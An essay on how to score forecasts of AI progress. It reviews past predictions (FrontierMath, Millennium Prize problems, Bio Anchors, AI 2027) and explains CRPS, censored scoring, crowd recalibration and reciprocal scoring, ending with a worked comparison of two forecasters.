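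The two FrontierMath results come from different crowds. The crowd that Epoch AI studied, AI Digest's followers, was almost exactly right, expecting a score of 40% by the end of 2025. The expert panel was far too low. Most of its members, answering months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Someone who always predicted faster progress than the other forecasters would have beaten the panel easily but gained nothing against AI Digest's followers. As with a peer score, how skilled this person looks depends on the other forecasters.

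Superforecasters haven't always predicted the slowest progress. In February 2026 the panel published forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. Matching them is not the same as beating them, but all three dates now look late, the superforecasters' least so.

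Todd's argument doesn't extend to GDP or employment. Most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on either by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Two Millennium Problems in one autumn

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance of it happening that year.

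AI then helped to solve two Millennium Prize problems within three months. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

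On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's AI over about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that it was correct.

One event that happened despite a 5% forecast is weak evidence against the forecaster, and low forecasts had been right before. The crowd gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025 on the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's models would solve one of these problems in 2025, which didn't happen.

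Suppose one person gave an event a 60% chance of happening in 2025 and again in 2026, another gave it 1% and then 5%, and it happened only in 2026. Their average Brier scores would be 0.26 and 0.45. The person who said 60% looks much better, although they had no idea which year it would happen and would have scored slightly better by saying 50% both times.

### What counts as solving a problem

The expert panel also answered a question about the Millennium Problems, but its wording makes the answers hard to interpret. LEAP (2025), the panel's report on that round, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public who answered in August and September 2025. They estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The median expert said 60% by 2040. For 2030, Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster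 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

The question settles as "yes" only after the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which its rules allow no sooner than two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, noticed this and gave only a 2% chance by 2027. He will almost certainly get an excellent score, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem that mathematicians had already solved. If it takes as long again, the 2030 question will also settle as "no", and forecasters who thought AI was decades away from such a result will get good scores.

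The wording may also matter for the 5% forecast. If that question required the Clay Institute's approval within the year, even 5% was too high. A Metaculus question is stricter in another way, since it requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a journal. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof, so it probably wouldn't count. The median forecast from the question's 17 forecasters was December 2035.

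Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median. His reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem, and the press later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI was the first to solve Navier–Stokes with AI, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. A forecaster who used this clue had information about which problem AI would solve, not just a general belief that progress would be fast.

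### How one input made Bio Anchors too slow

A single number can also make a forecast of AI progress too slow. In 2020 Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model for estimating when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. She estimated how much computation training such an AI would take, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and then calculated how quickly developers would reach that amount. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

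What developers can do depends on "effective compute", the amount of computation they can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model with later data. Cotra expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

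These figures imply that she expected the computation itself to grow about 2.8-fold a year, compared with an actual 3.6-fold. Suppose, as a simplified version of her model, that AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, and that growth is constant:

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both original estimates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
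| Corrected computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Corrected algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms removes most of the error. When John Crox put the newer data into a 2023 update of the model by Tom Davidson, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030. The growth rates are already known, though nobody can score the AGI date yet.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 16 months. She thought progress would be slower on harder problems, so she assumed a halving about every 32 months. The computation needed actually halved about every eight months. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy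 improvements.

Critics who said that the 2050s were too late now look right, though their reasons differed. Marius Hobbhahn, writing two years after Cotra, said that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and that was the input that mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would arrive sooner because either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would find a new approach. Existing methods did work quickly, and the new approach he expected hasn't appeared. Someone who merely disliked the date and subtracted twenty years would also have come close to the corrected estimate.

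### Predictions that were too fast

Taylor's list also contains many predictions that overestimated progress. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Another person predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best model in Taylor's review scored 37.2%. Taylor judges all three predictions wrong, though she warns that people who make bold public predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI.

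Todd agrees that the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but he thinks they were only slightly so. He suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress overall than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed they had described. At that speed, something the scenario expected after a year takes about 18 months. Their preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to 75%.

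Progress ran at different fractions of the predicted speed in different areas. Had everything moved at 65% of that speed, the scenario would have had the order of events exactly right. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while the median for individual predictions was 84%. Todd points out that the scenario was too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. No single change of speed would correct both the revenue forecast and the rest of the scenario.

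### When "faster" is enough

In both the 2022 tournament and the expert panel's benchmark forecasts, many forecasters were wrong in the same direction on many questions. This kind of shared error makes it easy for a forecaster to look skilled.

Suppose a crowd gives each of 20 AI milestones a 20% chance of happening by next year, and ten of them happen. One forecaster has no idea which ones will happen but thinks the crowd is too slow, and gives each a 50% chance. Another knows a lot about AI research and picks out ten milestones as likelier than the rest. Eight of those happen, and two of the other ten do. But this expert is as cautious as the crowd, and gives the likelier ten a 30% chance each and the rest 10%.

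| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.09 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Forecaster who says "faster" | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cautious expert | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The forecaster who says "faster" gets the best score despite knowing the least about the milestones. Recalibrating the expert's forecasts to 80% and 20% would improve the expert's score by lowering it to 0.16, but no recalibration can improve the score of the forecaster who says "faster".

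Adding more milestones doesn't solve the problem, because they all depend on the overall speed of AI progress, just as the policy questions in the earlier contest all depended on one election. If progress slows next year, a forecaster who habitually predicts faster progress than the crowd does will be less accurate than the crowd.

### Who knew what would come first?

Some forecasts have correctly predicted the order in which AI capabilities would develop. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the story *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits him with predicting that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents that work in groups. Believing only that AI would improve quickly wouldn't have been enough to predict that sequence. But his predictions about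 politics and culture mostly failed, and he is a single forecaster whom people remember because he did well.

Surveys that ask when AI will gain each of many abilities can test, on a larger scale, whether forecasters put those abilities in the right order. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers that covered abilities as different as folding laundry, writing high school essays and playing Angry Birds. A researcher can get the order right even if all their dates are ten years late.

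Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a similar test. She listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, including organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and five that it probably wouldn't, including writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. She expected to be right about four of the five in each list. The Navier–Stokes result almost certainly means she was wrong about the paper. Anyone who predicted faster progress on everything would have got the paper right, but only a forecaster who expected the paper before the birthday party would have shown that they knew which would come first.

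## Scoring forecasts of AI timelines before they are settled

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually AGI or something close to it. People choose careers and write laws based on timelines that nobody can score for years. Even then, there will be only one outcome, which is weak evidence of how good a probability forecast was.

The event is often loosely defined too. The AI Digest survey asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which Epoch AI said "seemingly" included robotics. Somebody who expects AI to write all software soon, but doubts that robots will fix pipes before 2050, would give very different dates depending on whether robotics counts. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found many old long-range forecasts too imprecise to judge. It also pointed out that a government agency may stop reliably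 measuring a quantity before the forecast comes due.

Evaluators can ask about earlier milestones instead, but these tend to arrive early or late together.

### A date with probabilities attached

A forecast needs a written test of whether the event has happened. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question should be easy to settle, although forecasters must partly predict Bostrom's opinions. A more direct test would list the tasks an AI must do, name the judges and specify what happens if a data source disappears.

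The forecaster also has to give more than one date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less can still think AGI will probably come after 2027. An evaluator who paid forecasters for naming the right year wouldn't learn how likely they thought the other years were.

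It is better to ask for the probability that the event will have happened by each of many dates. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date s, and H(s) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. At each date, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by then?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all dates. Like the Brier score, it is proper, and lower is better.

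Suppose the event happens in 2031, and the forecaster gives probabilities for the end of each year:

| | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that it has happened | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Has it happened? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |

The CRPS is 0.39 years. A forecaster certain of 2031 would score 0, and one certain of 2033 would score 2, the number of years they were off by.

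### Scoring a quiet period

When some events have not happened yet, it is a mistake to score only the ones that have, as Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They work for Australia's weather bureau, which has the same problem with floods that don't arrive within the forecast period.

One simulation used 10,000 products that broke down after six months on average. Two invented forecasters, Hannah and Penny, had the same information about each product, but Penny expected breakdowns too early. After four months, 21% of the products had broken. On those alone, Penny had a better CRPS than Hannah, 0.237 against 0.315, because the score included the early breakdowns, which suited her forecasts, but not the products that outlasted them.

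The remedy is to fix a check date, include every event, and add up the squared errors only up to that date. With a check date of six months, Hannah scored 0.232 and Penny 0.275. A median date can be scored in a similar way, by counting any date after the check date as the check date itself. This doesn't work for an average date, because two people might agree about every year until 2040 while one puts the remaining probability in the 2040s and the other in the 2500s. Their average dates would be centuries apart, but nothing that happens before 2040 could show who was right.

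Even with a sound interim score, the ranking of forecasters can reverse over time. In the same simulation, Omar had good information but expected breakdowns too late, while Muli had less information but used it correctly. Omar was ahead at six months (0.380 against 0.440) and behind at twelve (0.943 against 0.920). A forecaster who expects slow AI progress could likewise lead for years and then fall behind.

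The logarithmic score can also handle a quiet period. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give the formula, which in the form used here is

score so far = ln(1 − F(check date)) if the event has not happened

One forecaster might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving each year while another gives it 3%. The first then gives a year without AGI an 85% chance, and the second gives it 97%. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.85 = 1.14, so a year without AGI favours the second forecaster only slightly. After five such years the ratio is 1.14⁵, or about 1.9, and someone who initially trusted both forecasters equally should now favour the second by about two to one. But if AGI arrives, the ratio for that year is 0.15/0.03 = 5 in favour of the first forecaster, which cancels about twelve years without AGI.

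Five years without AGI shouldn't count much against a forecaster who gives it a 15% chance of arriving each year. Even if that forecast were exactly right, there would be a 44% chance of AGI not arriving in those five years.

Evaluators must not choose when to score forecasts in response to events. The method of Jonkers and colleagues assumes that, given what the forecaster knew, the time observation ends is unrelated to the time the event happens. An evaluator who waits for a breakthrough before publishing a ranking gives an unfair advantage to forecasters who predicted earlier dates. Forecasters also shouldn't be able to erase old forecasts. If someone has said "five years from now" every year since 2015, the evaluator should score every one of those forecasts.

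### Ten milestones may be worth two

Adding milestones helps less than it seems to, because they all depend on the overall speed of AI progress. Suppose there are n questions, and the scores on any two have a correlation of r. The average score then has the same margin of error as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With 100 questions it is 1.98, and no number of questions can bring it to more than 2.

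When an evaluator compares two forecasters, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on each question. If both forecasters expect the same overall speed of AI progress, much of their shared error cancels, and the questions provide more evidence about who is better. The comparison depends on little more than how fast AI actually progresses if they disagree mainly about speed.

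Paleka and colleagues recommend using several test periods. They also borrow an idea from finance, where investors judge a fund by how much its returns vary as well as by their average. Three rounds of ten milestones would count as about 5.5 independent questions if the rounds were unrelated. For AI, the rounds are probably related, because whatever speeds up progress in one year often continues into the next.

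### Moving the whole crowd by one amount

The records in the last section leave open whether a forecaster who beat a slow crowd knew anything except that the crowd was slow. An evaluator can test this by correcting the crowd for its slowness first:

1. On earlier questions, find out how late the crowd's median dates were. If they were typically two years late, the shift is two years.
2. Subtract two years from all of the crowd's dates on the new questions.
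3. Compare the forecaster with this shifted crowd.

A forecaster who just subtracts two years from each of the crowd's dates will match the shifted crowd forecast and get no credit. To do better, they have to know which milestones will come sooner, relative to the others, than the crowd thinks, or foresee a change in the overall pace of progress. Foreseeing a change in pace is also real knowledge, but a single correct guess about pace is weak evidence of it.

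The evaluator should correct the forecaster's dates in the same way, using their earlier record. Otherwise, an expert who is excellent at predicting the order of events but shares everyone else's bias toward late dates would look worse than the crowd's shifted forecast.

For yes/no questions, the evaluator can recalibrate the crowd's forecasts by multiplying their odds by a constant. A constant that raises a 20% forecast to 50% also raises 10% to 31% and 40% to 73%. The evaluator must estimate the constant from the same kind of crowd. A constant estimated from the slow expert panel, for example, would have made the benchmark forecasts of AI Digest's followers worse.

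For long-range forecasts, multiplying the waiting time may make more sense than subtracting a fixed number of years. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this when they graded *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which pushed the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

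Their grading also shows why forecasters should register the exact numbers beforehand. For the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, the result depended on which version of their prediction they graded. Progress ran at 1.04 times the speed of a central trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

An evaluator can avoid the speed problem by asking which of two milestones will come first, since the answer stays the same if every date moves by two years. But the question stays open until one of them happens.

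### Beating a line on a graph

A forecaster should also have to beat an extrapolation of past trends, which the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to do. Nardo argues that people with good records on AI capabilities owe much of their advantage to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. That took some courage when few others were doing it, but anyone can now easily do the same, so a new forecaster who only extends the line deserves little credit for expertise.

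The evaluator has to choose the trend line in advance, because an evaluator who picks it afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good or bad. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and the milestone is a 32-hour task, which is five doublings away. If the length doubles every eight months, AI will reach the milestone in 40 months, and if it doubles every four months, in 20. Both rates might fit the data, one over five years and the other over the last two. This choice led Todd to make some of his low forecasts. It is safest to register both trend lines.

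Some milestones, such as the first law that bans a type of AI, have no trend to extend. For these, the shifted crowd forecast may be the only reference available.

### Short questions from a long forecast

A forecaster with a model of how AGI will arrive can use it to make predictions about next year. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they filled *AI 2027* with checkable predictions so that they could learn from the results. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

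Such questions are useful only if rival models imply clearly different probabilities. If one model implies a 52% chance and the other 48%, the outcome favours one of them by a ratio of only 1.08, compared with 4 if they imply 80% and 20%.

Questions about benchmarks can fail to separate forecasters who disagree about AI timelines. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean, and gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A question about how much paid work AI will be doing in two years would probably separate them better than another question about benchmarks.

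The more basic objection is that forecasters who are right about next year may not be right about 2040. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts in the 2022 tournament but not extreme short-range ones. The short-range questions therefore gave little evidence of whether their worry was justified. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked from the same evidence, yet in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

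*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some contrary evidence. It checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues said the study undercuts the common claim that accuracy falls as forecasts extend further into the future. But they had chosen subjects that rarely change, where "no change" is a good forecast for decades, and AI changes much more often. Nardo adds that politics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that people who were right about capabilities have a worse record on both of those subjects.

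I would therefore treat short questions as a way to catch bad models.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring does not require the true answer, so evaluators can score forecasts without waiting for it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

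The method is meant to make forecasters put in effort. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if they all agree. They would win by all saying zero without thinking, all saying 100 million after a quick search, or all saying 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to match her forecast.

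The researchers tested this on 1,284 people, who forecast things like the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second.

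So reciprocal scoring can elicit effort, at least on short questions. Whether the effort goes into studying the world depends on what people think of one another. In the researchers' model, a forecaster chooses f to maximise

−α(f − truth)² − π(f − average of the others)² − cost of effort

where α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best choice is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. If they think everybody else is unbiased, the two are the same and honesty pays. But suppose a forecaster believes AGI will arrive in 2032 and expects the others to say 2044. If π is three times α, the best answer is 2041.

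This is a serious weakness for AI timelines, because forecasters have often shared the same error. Somebody who correctly saw in 2022 that superforecasters were underestimating the pace of AI progress would have scored better by matching their forecasts. Forecasters scored this way can do well just by knowing the other forecasters, whereas Forecaster A, who studied traders and not events, still had to be right about the outcomes in the end.

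Karger, Monrad and colleagues list this problem, along with laziness, collusion and private information. To address it, they suggest recruiting only people with strong records, which helps if the records are on similar questions. On private information, they calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That assumes they search independently, and it doesn't apply to an unpublished result inside an AI company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that if good forecasters expect weak ones to give a weak answer, everyone will converge on it.

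The researchers also tried the method on a harder problem. In August 2020, two teams of top forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID policies would save. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement doesn't show that the rankings were accurate, because both teams could have read the same studies. Their combined median forecast for American COVID deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though they put the average difference at 15%.

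Skill at predicting others is also a poor measure of whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who were better at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. The worried group's poor judgment could explain this, but so could people's common tendency to assume that others think as they do. Because of that tendency, anyone with a typical opinion would do well on this measure, whether or not the opinion was right.

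*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which seems the right role for it. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to think hard about questions that nobody can settle, but it can't show that their reasoning was good.

### A scorecard for two forecasters

Suppose that in January 2030 two forecasters, Faye and Otto, predict when six AI milestones will be reached. Faye's dates are always two years earlier than the crowd's. Otto knows which milestones are easier, but his dates are even later than the crowd's. The evaluator sets a check date at the end of 2039 and registers a trend extrapolation.

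| Milestone | Happened | Crowd | Faye | Otto | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031 | 2035 | 2033 | 2033 | 2032 |
| 2 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 | 2034 | 2034 |
| 3 | 2033 | 2037 | 2035 | 2036 | 2033 |
| 4 | 2034 | 2034 | 2032 | 2037 | 2036 |
| 5 | 2035 | 2038 | 2036 | 2038 | 2035 |
| 6 | 2036 | 2036 | 2034 | 2039 | 2038 |

Each forecast gives a 50% chance to the year shown and 25% to each of the years before and after it. On earlier questions, the crowd's and Otto's dates were typically two years too late, while Faye's and the trend's were right on average. The evaluator therefore subtracts two years from the crowd's and Otto's dates and leaves the others unchanged.

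| | Crowd | Faye | Otto | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS as forecast, in years | 1.79 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 0.96 |
| Average CRPS after the correction | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Rank correlation with the actual order | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

On the uncorrected scores, Faye beats the crowd and Otto comes last. Someone who had to plan in 2030 without any earlier records would have been better off with Faye's dates than with Otto's. But her lead over the crowd disappears after the correction, because her dates are the same as the shifted crowd's, and her dates are also worse than the trend's. If the milestone scores have a correlation of 0.5, her lead rests on the equivalent of only 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent questions.

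Otto's corrected dates are the most accurate. They are closer than the shifted crowd's on five of the six milestones and equally close on the other. If Otto knew no more than the crowd and the remaining errors were independent, he would have a 1 in 32 chance of being closer on all five. That is decent evidence from six questions, though an evaluator would want another round before relying on it.

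Faye and Otto also forecast when AGI will arrive. Faye gives it a 15% chance of arriving each year, and Otto gives it 3%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, the ten years without AGI favour Otto by 3.7 to 1. If it then arrives in 2040, the ratio becomes 1.3 to 1 in favour of Faye.
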